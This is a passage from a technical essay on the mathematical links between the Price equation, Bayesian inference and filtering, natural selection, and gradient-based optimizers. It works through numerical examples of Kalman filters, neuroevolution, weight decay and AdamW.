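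E_q̂(log L) − D(q̂‖q)

where L is the likelihood, q is the prior and E_q̂ is an average weighted by q̂. The second part is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

D(q̂‖q) = Σq̂ᵢ log(q̂ᵢ/qᵢ)

It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A good approximation therefore gives more weight to hypotheses that fit the data, without moving further from the prior than the data justify.

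Frank derives this trade-off from the Price equation by choosing a character that produces it. Each hypothesis has the character log Lᵢ before the update and log Lᵢ − log(q̂ᵢ/qᵢ) after it. The selection term is then the gain in average log-likelihood, and the transmission term is −D(q̂‖q).

For the coin, with natural logarithms and the exact posterior as q̂, the average log-likelihood rises from −0.842 to −0.565, a gain of 0.277. The divergence is 0.128, so the total rises by 0.149. No other q̂ gives a larger rise. Putting all the probability on a bias of 0.8 gives a larger gain in log-likelihood, 0.619, but the divergence is 1.099, so the total falls by 0.480. *Bio-inspired feedback-circuit implementation of discrete, free energy optimizing, winner-take-all computations* expresses Bayes' rule in general as the solution to this maximization problem.

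The same toss therefore gives different transmission terms for different characters.

| Character | Selection | Transmission | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of the coin | +0.12 | 0 | +0.12 |
| Relative likelihood of a head | +0.24 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Log-likelihood, with the penalty for leaving the prior | +0.277 | −0.128 | +0.149 |

In the last two rows, the character includes the probabilities of the hypotheses, so it changes whenever they do. A negative term in either row therefore doesn't mean that a hypothesis was copied badly. The divergence is still a useful measure of how far beliefs have moved, and the pull towards a prior appears in optimizers as weight decay.

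### Hypotheses that start at zero

With fixed hypotheses, Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among them. A hypothesis with a prior of zero also has a posterior of zero, because zero times any likelihood is zero. Selection has the same limitation, since a type with no members has no offspring, but mutation can introduce the type later.

Suppose the coin's true bias is 0.7, which isn't on our list. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the odds favour 0.8 over 0.5 by about 224 to 1, and over 0.2 by far more. As the tosses continue, the mean settles at 0.8. Shalizi shows that, under certain conditions, the probability concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, even if all of them are wrong.

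Statisticians usually deal with this by starting with a wider set of hypotheses. For the coin, we could spread the prior evenly over every bias between 0 and 1. The same 100 tosses would then give a posterior mean of 71/102, or about 0.696, and the transmission term would still be zero. This prior gives a positive probability to every small interval, though not to any single value. For more complicated problems, Shalizi reviews results that require the prior to give some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, measured by the divergence, and to limit the weight on very flexible hypotheses. Some such limits are necessary because the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed that even natural-looking priors can fail to lead to the truth.

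Predictions can be good even when every hypothesis is false. In Shalizi's example, a random process produces a string of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. The hypotheses are *Markov chains*, in which the probability of the next digit depends on a fixed number of previous digits. This memory can be any finite length, but none of the chains is correct, because a finite memory isn't always enough to determine whether a long block of 1s has reached an even length. As data accumulate, the probability moves to chains with longer and longer memories. Their combined predictions converge on the true probabilities, even though every chain gives each digit a positive probability at every step and so allows the string 010, which never occurs.

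A larger prior doesn't help when somebody thinks of a hypothesis that wasn't in it. Suppose that after the first head we add the hypothesis that the bias is 0.9, with a probability of 10%. If we reduce the probabilities of the other three by a tenth, the mean rises from 0.62 to 0.648. The new hypothesis has no ancestor, so the extra 0.028 belongs to the term for newcomers, 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.62). Bayes' rule doesn't determine the 10%. If we had included 0.9 from the start with a prior of 10%, the head would have raised its probability to 1/6. To keep our beliefs from depending on when we thought of a hypothesis, we would have to recalculate them with that hypothesis in the prior.

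To accommodate new hypotheses, Abner Shimony proposed reserving some probability for a *catch-all* hypothesis, which stands for every theory that nobody has formulated yet. A new theory takes its initial probability from the catch-all. The catch-all is then its parent, so the Price equation can count the new theory's arrival as transmission, but only if we can give the catch-all a character value. The catch-all also has no obvious likelihood, which makes it hard to update. *Reverse Bayesianism*, a rule from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, requires the old hypotheses to keep their relative probabilities when a new one appears. In the example, the original three stay in the ratio 2:5:8, but the rule doesn't determine how much probability the new hypothesis gets.

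Neither rule explains where new hypotheses come from. *Model averaging, optimal inference, and habit formation* considers this question for brains and points to structure learning, in which a learner infers how hidden variables depend on one another. Structure learning treats the invention of a model as selection from a larger set of possible models, so it doesn't explain where that set comes from.

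### When the world moves

So far the coin has kept the same bias. Suppose instead that after every toss there is a 10% chance that somebody replaces it with a fair coin. After a head, we first update the probabilities to 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15 as before. We then allow for the possible replacement by moving a tenth of the probability on 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.5, which lowers the mean from 0.62 to 0.608.

This is the prediction step of Bayesian tracking. A hypothesis now refers to the coin's current bias, and some of the probability on "the bias is 0.8" moves to "the bias is 0.5". The average change in bias is −0.03 for the 0.8 hypothesis, +0.03 for 0.2 and zero for 0.5. Weighted by the posterior, these changes average −0.012, so over the whole round selection adds 0.12 to the mean bias and transmission subtracts 0.012.

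In biology, the equivalent model is the *replicator–mutator equation*, in which types grow in proportion to their fitness and then partly turn into other types:

q′ᵢ = ΣⱼqⱼwⱼKⱼᵢ/w̄

Here Kⱼᵢ is the fraction of type j's offspring that belong to type i. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) shows that the equation also describes Bayesian prediction in a *hidden Markov model*, where an unobserved state changes at random between observations. Kⱼᵢ is then the probability that state j turns into state i. The prediction step has the same form as mutation, and like mutation it can raise a hypothesis's probability from zero. If we had given the fair coin a prior of zero, it would have a probability of 10% after the first prediction. A bias of 0.7 would still have a probability of zero, because no state on the list turns into it.

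The transmission term depends on when we count. Akyıldız also derives a "mutator–replicator" equation, which runs from one posterior to the next, so prediction comes before observation. Suppose the second toss is also a head. Of the probability that was on 0.8, nine tenths stays there, where the likelihood of a head is 0.8, and one tenth moves to 0.5, where the likelihood is 0.5. Observing a head therefore gives more weight to the part that stayed, so the average descendant has a bias of about 0.781, and Δz is −0.019 instead of −0.03. The transmission term now includes part of the effect of the second head, as happens when a biologist counts offspring late.

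We can also empty the term again by changing both the units and the character. Let each hypothesis be a complete history of the coin, such as "0.8 for three tosses and fair from then on", and let z be the bias on the tenth toss. Each history has a fixed value of z, and observations change only its probability. The term is no longer empty if z is the coin's bias *now*, because "now" refers to a different toss in each round.

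### The Kalman filter

The *Kalman filter* tracks a moving quantity whose changes and measurement errors both follow bell curves. Engineers use it to estimate positions from noisy measurements. In the simplest case, an object follows a random walk along a line. At each step its position changes by a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1, and a sensor then measures the position with error variance 2.

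Suppose that before a measurement, our estimate of the position is 10 with a variance of 2. The sensor reads 14. Because the estimate and the sensor are equally uncertain, the new estimate is halfway between them, at 12. The variance falls to

(2 × 2)/(2 + 2) = 1

The object then takes another random step. Our best estimate stays at 12, because the object is as likely to go left as right, but the variance rises from 1 to 2. The next measurement will cut it back to 1, whatever the sensor reads.

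If z is the position, the measurement raises the mean by 2 through selection. The transmission term is zero because a hypothesis that the object was at 12.5 turns into a range of hypotheses centred on 12.5. This spread doubles the uncertainty without changing the mean.

To see the increase in the Price equation, we need a different character. Suppose the sensor had read 10, so that the estimate stayed at 10, and let z be the squared distance from 10. Its mean equals the variance. The measurement reduces the mean from 2 to 1 by making distant positions less probable, so selection contributes −1. The random step adds 1 on average to every hypothesis's squared distance, so transmission contributes +1. The two cancel in the same way as selection and mutation at balance. (A growing variance can also be a sign of exploration, but here it only reflects what we don't know about the object's movement.)

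The balance is stable. If we start with a variance of 10, the first measurement reduces it to about 1.67 and the random step raises it to 2.67. After the next two rounds it is 2.14 and then 2.03. If the object never moved, the variance would keep falling, from 2 to 1, then 2/3, then 1/2, and each measurement would have less influence than the one before.

For a moving object, the latest measurement gets a weight of one half at steady state, the previous one a quarter, the one before that an eighth, and so on. Akyıldız argues from this kind of forgetting that evolution under the replicator–mutator equation is more like tracking than learning, which he takes to mean estimating a model's fixed parameters. Under mild conditions, the effect of old observations fades exponentially, so a population may reflect its recent environments and mutations rather than its whole past.

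The transmission term is zero in the random walk only because the walk has no drift. If the object's position also shrank by 10% at each step, an estimate of 12 would become 10.8, and the term would be −1.2.

### Particle filters

For many problems, the beliefs don't follow a simple curve that a formula can update. A *particle filter* represents them with many samples, called particles, each of which is one possible state. The filter weights each particle by its likelihood and draws a new set at random using those weights, so particles with a high likelihood tend to leave several copies and others none. It then moves each copy at random, according to the model of how the state changes.

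Without the random movement, every particle would be a copy of one in the original set. After enough rounds, all of them might be copies of the same one. To prevent this, practitioners sometimes perturb the particles even when the quantity being estimated is fixed. This departs from exact updating because it treats a fixed quantity as if it were moving, but it lets a set of particles near 0.8 reach a true bias of 0.7.

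The random movements belong to the transmission term. Their average has an expected value of zero, but it is rarely exactly zero in a single run. With 100 particles and movements of variance 1, that average has a standard deviation of 0.1.

This procedure closely resembles the Wright–Fisher model from population genetics, in which each member of the next generation gets a parent at random, with probability proportional to the parent's fitness. Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2022) state in *Bayes and Darwin* that the two algorithms are equivalent. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* likewise pairs prediction with mutation and likelihood with the fitness landscape.

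### Is natural selection Bayesian inference?

In *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference*, Campbell (2016) argues that natural selection is a process of Bayesian inference. Campbell defines Bayesian inference as any process that involves a Bayesian update, and many mathematical descriptions of natural selection are equivalent to Bayes' theorem.

Shalizi makes a more modest claim, that "Bayesian updating also follows the replicator equation", and calls it an "extra simple case" of the equation. Iacovacci takes this as a warning against inferring that anything that follows the replicator equation is Bayesian updating. If quantities grow in proportion to their size, their shares of the total follow the replicator equation. This is true of savings accounts with different interest rates, but we wouldn't call the change in their shares an inference about interest rates.

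Mathematically, the fitness of a type can also depend on how common the other types are, whereas the likelihood of heads for a coin with a bias of 0.8 is 0.8 however many people believe in that bias. If rare types have an advantage, selection can preserve several types indefinitely, whereas Bayesian updating with enough data normally eliminates all but the best hypotheses. Harper accepts that Bayesian inference is formally a special case of the replicator equation, but considers the connection more than a coincidence. An evolutionarily stable state is one that nearby mutants can't invade. In the continuous version of the equation, a population near such a state moves steadily closer to it, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, even if fitness depends on frequency.

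In some cases the match between selection and Bayesian updating is more than formal. For example, three types of plant might prepare 20%, 50% and 80% of their seeds for a wet year and the rest for a dry one, with only the seeds suited to the year surviving. If the types start out equally common, a wet year changes their frequencies to 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, as the head did for the coin. The likelihood here is a physical property of each plant, the share of its seeds that match the weather. *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference* (2025) analyses a similar case, in which organisms carry models of their surroundings and use them to turn free energy into work. How efficiently an organism does this determines its growth relative to the others, and the population as a whole follows Bayes' rule.

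Czégel and colleagues argue for such a link between evolution and prediction. They say the frequencies of types in a population can optimally encode the regularities of a changing environment and so predict future environments. They also discuss the limits of the analogy, but their work answers some objections to it. Iacovacci objects that the match applies only to infinite populations without mutation, but particle filters are finite populations, and their prediction step corresponds to mutation. Iacovacci also cites Akyıldız as showing that the replicator–mutator equation can't be a Bayesian update. This is true of a single application of Bayes' rule, but Akyıldız presents the whole round as Bayesian inference about a changing state, with prediction as one of its two steps.

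Csillag, Giaffar and colleagues (2025) build on the particle-filter result in *From Bayes to Darwin*. In their computer model, selection favors collectives of units that more accurately infer the statistics of an environment. The model starts with two units and a few rounds of noisy copying, without heredity or cumulative change, and Darwinian evolution emerges among the units. This supports the idea that selection can carry out inference in a suitable system, but it doesn't establish that natural populations generally do so.

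The prediction step raises a further difficulty for the analogy. In Bayesian tracking, the transition probabilities are supposed to describe how the world changes. In organisms, mutation rates depend on copying errors and repair, and needn't match the rate or direction of environmental change. If we use the Kalman filter from the example, with its assumed process variance of 1, on an object that never moves, it will keep giving each new measurement a weight of one half, and the variance of its error will settle at 2/3 instead of falling towards zero. Similarly, a well-adapted population in a constant environment goes on producing harmful mutants. Akyıldız suggests that a population could tune its mutation mechanism if different subgroups mutated in different ways and selection favoured some of them. A *nested particle filter* tunes the transition probabilities of a statistical model in this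 way, though he would still call the result tracking.

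## Where does a gradient step go when one parameter vector is trained?

When gradient descent trains a single parameter vector, there are no shares to redistribute, so the Price equation, taken literally, puts each step entirely in the transmission term. In Frank's force–metric–bias law, the same step is force, which comes from the selection term.

### A population of one

Suppose a model has one parameter θ and its performance is U(θ) = −θ²/2, which is highest at θ = 0. At θ = 1 the slope of performance is −1, so a gradient step with η = 0.1 moves θ from 1 to 0.9.

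The old vector is the only ancestor, and the new one is its only descendant. The ancestor's line makes up the whole population before and after the step, so Δq is zero and so is the selection term, because a covariance is zero unless at least two members differ. The transmission term is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which is the entire step.

The change is all transmission whichever character we choose and however long the step is. Performance, for example, rises from −0.5 to −0.405, and the transmission term is the whole gain of 0.095. Ten gradient steps bring θ to about 0.349, and if we treat them as one step, the transmission term is again the whole change in θ, −0.651.

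When several vectors are trained side by side, the whole change in their mean is still transmission, as long as nobody copies or deletes a vector. Suppose three vectors start at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. One gradient step moves them by −0.05, −0.1 and −0.15, so their mean falls from 1 to 0.9. Their performances differ, but each has exactly one descendant, so their fitnesses are equal and the covariance is zero. If an engineer then replaces the worst vector, at 1.35, with a copy of the best, at 0.45, selection lowers the mean by a further 0.3, to 0.6.

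*Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (Frank, 2017) agrees with the literal reading. This earlier paper assigns changes in the members' values to the second part of the equation, the transmission term, and a gradient step is such a change. In genetics, most of what mutation adds to this term lowers fitness, whereas in gradient descent the term contains everything the model learns.

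### From a covariance to a gradient

Frank derives the law from a population of vectors, with θ as the character and fitness scaled so that its average is 1. The selection term is then Cov(w, θ). The first step is to fit a straight line to fitness:

wᵢ = a + fθᵢ + ζᵢ

Here a is a constant, f is the slope and ζᵢ is the part of fitness that doesn't vary with θ. Substituting this into the covariance gives

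Cov(w, θ) = f Var(θ)

With several parameters, the variance becomes a covariance matrix M, which records how much each parameter varies and how the parameters vary together. The slope becomes a list f of the slopes for each parameter, each taken with the other parameters held fixed. The selection term is then Mf, which biologists know as the Lande equation.

A parameter that has no effect on fitness can still move if it covaries with one that does. Suppose two parameters each have a variance of 0.1 and a covariance of 0.05, and only the first affects fitness, with a slope of −1. Selection moves the first by −0.1 and, because of the covariance, the second by −0.05.

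The next step treats the transmission term in a similar way, by fitting a line of fitness on the *changes* in the parameters:

E(wΔθ) = Cβ + γ = b

γ is the plain average of the changes, C is their covariance matrix, and β is the slope of fitness on them. In the earlier example of two parents with one and three offspring, suppose that only the second parent's offspring slip by 0.5. The plain average over the parents is −0.25. The other part, Cβ, adds −0.125 because the parent whose offspring slipped has more of them. So far, b is the same thing as the transmission term. Frank then adds the noise ξ, which averages zero.

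Frank gets from a population to a single vector by letting the vectors converge on their mean. As they do, the performance surface between them becomes closer to linear, and the fitted slopes approach the gradient. But the variances also shrink, so if M is still the covariance matrix, Mf shrinks to zero, leaving no selection, as in a population of one.

Frank avoids this in the law by replacing M. Once the population has shrunk to a point, M no longer has to be a covariance matrix and can be any suitable *metric*, a matrix that determines how far a given force moves the parameters in each direction. For gradient descent, Frank sets M = ηI, where I is the identity matrix, so each parameter moves by η times its own slope. In the example, M is 0.1 and f is −1, so the force part is −0.1 and b is zero. Only changes that don't come from the gradient, such as weight decay and momentum, remain in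 b.

The algorithm's designer therefore supplies the step size, which is not the limit of the variance as the population shrinks. Other choices of M give other algorithms. *Newton's method*, for example, uses the inverse of the surface's curvature, so it takes long steps where the slope changes slowly and short steps where it changes fast. For U = −θ²/2 this gives M = 1, and one step from θ = 1 reaches the optimum.

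Another choice for M is the inverse of the *Fisher information matrix*, which averages curvature over many possible vectors and needs a probability for each. Training a single vector doesn't supply these probabilities, so Frank makes each one proportional to an exponential function of the vector's performance. He acknowledges that calculating the matrix requires an arbitrary assumption. The possible vectors form a population, but it is used only to calculate M. For U = −θ²/2, the simplest version gives a bell curve with a variance of 1, so M is again 1.

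Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps running averages of past gradients. Frank also treats the sequence of vectors Adam has passed through as a kind of population, from which Adam estimates M. These vectors replaced one another over time and never competed for a share of anything. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (Farzulla, 2026) similarly distinguishes a distribution across many institutions at one date from the history of a single institution.

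The replacement of M has a rationale. If moving by Δθ carries a penalty of Δθ²/(2M), the step that maximizes the gain in performance minus this penalty is Mf. With a slope of −1 and M = 0.1, the gain is −Δθ and the penalty is 5Δθ², so the best step is −0.1. Similarly, Frank shows that selection raises average fitness more than any other frequency change of the same size, as measured by a standard distance between probability distributions. In both cases, M reflects how hard it is to move in each direction. Frank attributes the trade-off between gain and distance to any learning algorithm in the preprint, but to many learning algorithms in the version published in the journal *Entropy* in October 2025.

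### Copying or performance

The Price equation classifies changes by whether they come from differences in copying, but for a single vector, Frank's law classifies them by how they relate to performance. A change along the slope of performance is force, and any other deterministic change is bias.

| Change | Price equation | Frank's law |
|---|---|---|
| Better vectors leave more copies | Selection | Mf |
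| One vector takes a gradient step | Transmission | Mf |
| One vector shrinks through weight decay | Transmission | b |
| Mutation shifts the average of a population | Transmission | b |

Only the second row differs in substance, but in plain gradient descent that row describes the whole process. We therefore can't infer anything about the size of an optimizer's transmission term from a small b.

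The population form of the law and the single-vector form can split the same computation into different terms. The three vectors that we trained side by side have equal fitness, so the slope of fitness on θ is zero and the population form gives b = −0.1. If we instead apply the single-vector form to each vector, the steps of −0.05, −0.1 and −0.15 are all force and b is zero. A hierarchical version of the law would count these steps as force within each vector. Frank recognises part of this difficulty, noting that for a single vector the components of bias "lose their statistical meaning".

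Sorting by performance can still be useful because it groups the processes that find improvements. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, compares natural selection with *backpropagation*, the method that calculates the gradient in a neural network. It works backwards from the error to find how much each parameter contributed. Frank argues that selection does something similar with genes, since an organism's reproductive success changes the frequencies of the genes that contributed to it. In both cases, interactions among genes or among parameters make the attribution imperfect.

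The 2026 article adds that any causal reading of the algebra requires further assumptions. Philosophers have argued over such readings of the Price equation itself. Glymour's *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation* (2026) objects to Okasha and Otsuka's account and argues that partial derivatives of the equation's right-hand side give a better one. That criticism concerns the original equation, so it doesn't settle whether Frank's step from a population to a point is sound.

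### Are M, f and b enough?

Frank defends the step by arguing that the update depends only on M, f, the parts of b and the noise. If we know these, we can reconstruct the change in the mean exactly without knowing the frequencies. Frank writes that a covariance matrix "is just a metric matrix". On this view, the formula applies equally well whether M describes a real population or comes from a designer.

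We can check the defence with two populations that have the same M and f but different members. In both, the mean of θ is 0, the variance is 1 and relative fitness is 1 + 0.5θ, so the slope is 0.5.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Members before | 50% at −1, 50% at 1 | 80% at −0.5, 20% at 2 |
| Members after | 25% at −1, 75% at 1 | 60% at −0.5, 40% at 2 |
| Change in mean | +0.5 | +0.5 |
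| Variance after | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The defence holds for this update. Both means rise by M × f = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, even though the populations look different. But the variance falls in A and rises in B, where the rare vector at 2 has become more common. If the slope stays at 0.5, the next round of selection moves A's mean by 0.375 and B's by 0.75. To predict the second update from the first, we would therefore need to know the frequencies.

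This doesn't contradict Frank, who claims sufficiency only for the change in the vector's location, but it does mark a difference between the processes. In a population, M results from earlier selection and transmission, whereas in gradient descent the algorithm specifies M, and the previous step need not affect it.

We also can't use sufficiency to identify the process behind an update. If a parameter moved by −0.1, which is 0.1 times a slope of −1, we can't tell whether the 0.1 was a variance or a step size. Frank calls the law "simply a notational partition of change" and values it for the connections it reveals. We can judge the connection between selection and gradient descent by running both on the same problem.

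### A cloud of vectors and a single point

We can replace the single vector at θ = 1 with a population of vectors whose values are normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 0.1. Performance is still U = −θ²/2, and each vector leaves exact copies of itself in proportion to e^U.

Multiplying one bell curve by another gives a third. The inverses of the variances add up, as they do when a Kalman filter combines an estimate with a measurement, so the new variance is

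1/(10 + 1) = 0.091

The new mean is 10/11, or 0.909, so selection has moved it by −0.091. A gradient step with η = 0.1 moves a single vector by −0.1.

The two steps differ because the cloud covers a range of slopes. When the cloud is a bell curve, the slope of relative fitness on θ equals the slope of performance averaged over the *offspring*. The offspring have a mean θ of 0.909, so f is −0.909, compared with −1 at the starting point. The approximation improves as the cloud narrows, as Frank's derivation requires, but the steps also get smaller. With a variance of 0.01, selection moves the mean by −0.0099, and a gradient step with η = 0.01 moves the vector by −0.01.

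The analogy is good for one step but gets worse when we repeat the step, because selection reduces the variance. The second round starts with a variance of 0.091 instead of 0.1, and the third with 0.083. To restore the original variance, the population needs 0.009 of new variance in each round. Exact copying can't provide it, so it has to come from transmission, for example through small random mutations. The table gives the mean of θ under each process.

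| Rounds | Selection with exact copying | Selection with fresh variance | Gradient descent, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.386 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.00007 | 0.00003 |

Selection stays fairly close to gradient descent when it has fresh variance. Otherwise, each round moves the mean less than the one before, and the mean is still 0.091 from the optimum after 100 rounds.

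The Price equation for θ doesn't show this dependence. As with body size, unbiased mutations don't move the expected mean, so the transmission term is zero in both versions. The difference appears when the character is performance instead. Suppose the cloud has reached the optimum, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.1. Its average performance is −0.05. Selection raises this to about −0.0455 by narrowing the cloud, and mutation lowers it back to −0.05 by widening it. The selection term is +0.0045 and the transmission term is −0.0045, a mutation–selection balance.

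A single vector at the optimum has a performance of 0 and stays there. Gradient descent can maintain its step size without worse performance, because η is a number in a formula and doesn't require any vectors to be away from the optimum. But it does need a performance function whose slope it can calculate. Selection needs only the performance of each vector, so it also works where the slope is unknown or doesn't exist.

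The cloud also limits the directions in which selection can move. Suppose a second parameter affects performance just as strongly but has the same value in every vector. Selection does not change it because its variance is zero, while gradient descent changes both parameters. Frank makes the same point about populations that lack genetic variation in a useful direction.

Some algorithms keep a population but control its variance. *CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws candidate vectors from a bell curve, ranks them by performance and moves the centre of the curve towards the better ones. It also adjusts the curve's shape, widening it in directions where performance changes gradually. According to Frank, this avoids the loss of variance that slows biological populations after strong selection. Drawing the next candidates from the adjusted curve supplies new variance,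 which a biological population gets only through mutation or some other process.

### When mutation and acceptance imitate a gradient

Selection can approximate gradient descent even without a standing population. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a simple search that never calculates a gradient. It starts with one neural network and repeats three steps:

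1. Add a small random number to every parameter, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of σ².
2. Calculate the loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce.
3. Keep the mutated network if its loss is no higher. If its loss is higher by Δ, keep it with probability e^(−βΔ) and otherwise return to the old network.

The number β determines how strict the search is. If β is infinite, the search never accepts an increase in loss.

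The acceptance rule makes θ drift downhill on average even though the mutations have no preferred direction. Suppose the loss is θ²/2, θ is 1, β is 10 and each mutation is equally likely to be +0.01 or −0.01. The search always accepts a move to 0.99, but it accepts a move to 1.01 only about 90% of the time because that move raises the loss by about 0.01. The average change in θ is therefore about −0.00048 per mutation.

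Whitelam and colleagues proved that for small mutations and finite β, the search behaves like gradient descent with a step size of

η = βσ²/2

plus random noise. In the example this gives 0.0005, close to the −0.00048 we found at a slope of 1. If β is infinite, the average change still points down the gradient, but its length is σ/√(2π), about 0.4σ, however steep the slope is. This corresponds to a variant known as clipped gradient descent.

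The step size here depends on the actual variance of the mutations. To produce this variance, the search has to test some networks that it then rejects. With infinite β and very small mutations, it rejects about half of the networks it tests.

The proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture, but it does assume that the loss is a fixed function of the parameters and that a mutation changes β times the loss only slightly. The match is exact only as the size of the mutations approaches zero. Whitelam and colleagues tested whether it holds for mutations of a practical size by training networks to reproduce a sine curve.

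- **A small network with 90 parameters and infinite β.** Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent. The average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, with some discrepancy in the largest parameters. At the time of the comparison, gradient descent had taken a million steps and each run had tried ten million mutations.
- **A deep network with 7,489 parameters and infinite β.** Averaging the parameters over 100 runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent.
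- **A network with 256 hidden units and β = 1,000.** Individual runs looked little like gradient descent. The average of 1,000 runs did, though less precisely than in the small network.

The match held only when mutations were small enough. With somewhat larger mutations, the networks still learned but followed a different path, and with very large ones they didn't learn at all. The result also covers only the simplest kind of evolutionary search. Whitelam and colleagues note that it doesn't extend to methods in which networks exchange information or mutations change a network's structure.

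These tests use many runs only to average out the noise. No run copies another, so they resemble the three vectors that we trained side by side. The runs' average loss matches that of gradient descent, so some runs must do better than gradient descent. Whitelam and colleagues see this as a sign that genetic algorithms could compete with gradient methods. Genetic algorithms periodically copy the best networks over the others, which would add selection *between* runs.

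Within a single run, the improvement can appear in either the selection term or the transmission term of the Price equation, depending on when we count. If we count once per round, one network has one descendant, and the whole change is transmission. Suppose we also count the candidates in the middle of a round, with θ = 1, infinite β and mutations of +0.01 or −0.01. The parent first produces an exact copy and a mutant, which is pure transmission. The acceptance rule then keeps one of the two, which is pure selection.

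| Mutation | Transmission | Selection | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01, accepted | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.01 |
| +0.01, rejected | +0.005 | −0.005 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | −0.005 | −0.005 |

With the finer count, selection accounts for all of the average improvement. No such count exists for gradient descent, because it calculates the slope from a derivative and never produces a candidate that it could reject.

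## What do weight decay and momentum add?

For plain gradient descent, the bias term in Frank's law is zero, but most optimizers for large models add two kinds of bias. *Weight decay* shrinks every parameter a little at each step, and *momentum* carries part of the earlier steps into the current one.

### Where weight decay comes to rest

With weight decay, the update is

Δθ = η(∇U − λθ)

where ∇U is the slope of performance and λ is the strength of the decay. The bias is −ηλθ, a pull towards zero that grows with the size of the parameter.

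Suppose that performance depends on one parameter as U = −h(θ − θ_opt)²/2. The curvature h determines how steeply performance falls on either side of the best value, θ_opt. The slope is h(θ_opt − θ), and the parameter stops moving where the slope equals λθ:

**θ\* = θ_opt · h/(h + λ)**

The table compares a steep and a flat parameter, with θ_opt = 1, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.1.

| | Steep (h = 1) | Flat (h = 0.01) |
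|---|---|---|
| Resting value θ* | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| Force at rest | +0.0091 | +0.00091 |
| Bias at rest | −0.0091 | −0.00091 |
| Performance lost | 0.0041 | 0.0041 |

Weight decay leaves the steep parameter at 91% of its best value and the flat one at 9%, yet the two shifts reduce performance by the same amount. Weight decay therefore removes most of the value of a parameter that contributes little to performance. Frank notes that engineers often drop the parameters that end up near zero.

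This resembles mutation–selection balance, in which a harmful mutation settles at a frequency of μ/s. Here the parameter falls short of its best value by a fraction λ/(h + λ), which is close to λ/h when decay is weak. The decay rate λ corresponds to the mutation rate μ, and the curvature h to the strength of selection s.

The resemblance ends when decay is strong. If μ exceeds s in the two-type population, the fitter type disappears. Weight decay has no such threshold and only shrinks the parameter, to half of its best value when λ equals h and to a tenth when λ is nine times h. The parameter never reaches zero because near zero the decay almost vanishes, while the slope of performance is still about hθ_opt. In the population, selection for the fitter type weakens along with mutation as that type becomes rare, so mutation can eliminate it.

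The Price equation also represents the two balances differently. Selection and mutation are separate terms that cancel, whereas the gradient and the decay are both part of the transmission term, which is zero at rest. We see them cancel only when we split the step by Frank's rule.

### Bias or penalty?

We can write the same decay into the objective. Let J = U − λθ²/2, which is performance minus a penalty for large parameters. The slope of J is ∇U − λθ, so plain gradient descent on J takes exactly the same steps as gradient descent on U with weight decay.

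At θ = 0.5, for example, the steep parameter moves by 0.045, which is a force of 0.05 and a bias of −0.005 if performance is U, or a force of 0.045 and no bias if performance is J. The size of b therefore depends on which function we call performance. One reason to choose U is that engineers usually judge a finished model by its error on new data, without the penalty.

The choice between a penalty and a separate decay matters in practice in Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. This division rescales everything in the gradient, including the slope of a penalty. *AdamW*, a version of Adam by Loshchilov and Hutter, subtracts ηλθ separately, without rescaling it. Suppose the division multiplies one parameter's step by 10 and another's by 0.1. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the parameters shrink by the following amounts per step.

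| | Scaling factor 10 | Scaling factor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam with a penalty | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| AdamW | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With the penalty, the rates differ by a factor of 100, and the parameter with the larger past gradients shrinks less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a flaw in the penalty, on the grounds that decay should be uniform. It gives 0.1 as a typical λ for language models. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) describes AdamW as the standard optimizer for pretraining, the long first phase of training a language model.

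To reproduce AdamW's decay with penalties inside Adam, we would need a λ of 0.01 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, and to revise both whenever the scaling factors changed. So a separate bias term describes AdamW more simply than a penalty does.

Even so, AdamW's decay affects what the algorithm optimizes. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) cites proofs that it amounts to a limit on the size of the parameters. For example, if the gradient is steady, Adam's step is about η long, however large the gradient is. Decay cancels this step when λ|θ| = 1, so the parameter can't grow beyond 1/λ, or 10 if λ is 0.1. The curvature, which determined the resting value in plain gradient descent, doesn't affect this limit.

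*Cautious Weight Decay* proposes applying decay to a parameter only when the optimizer is moving it towards zero. If the steep parameter starts at 0, the gradient pushes it up towards 1 and the decay stays off. If it starts at 2, the gradient and the decay both push it down. Either way, it settles at 1 instead of 0.909, and the paper proves more generally that the method optimizes the original loss. This decay is still a change outside the gradient, but it depends on the direction in which performance improves, so it doesn't fit Frank's description of weight decay as a bias independent of performance.

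### Weight decay as a prior

In Bayesian terms, a preference for small parameters is a prior. If U is the logarithm of the likelihood, adding the penalty is equivalent to multiplying the likelihood by a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The posterior then peaks at θ*, the resting value under weight decay.

But a prior enters only once, so the data gradually outweigh it. Suppose each observation has a curvature of 1 and points to θ = 1, and λ is 0.1. The posterior peaks at 10/10.1, or 0.990, after ten observations and at 0.999 after 100.

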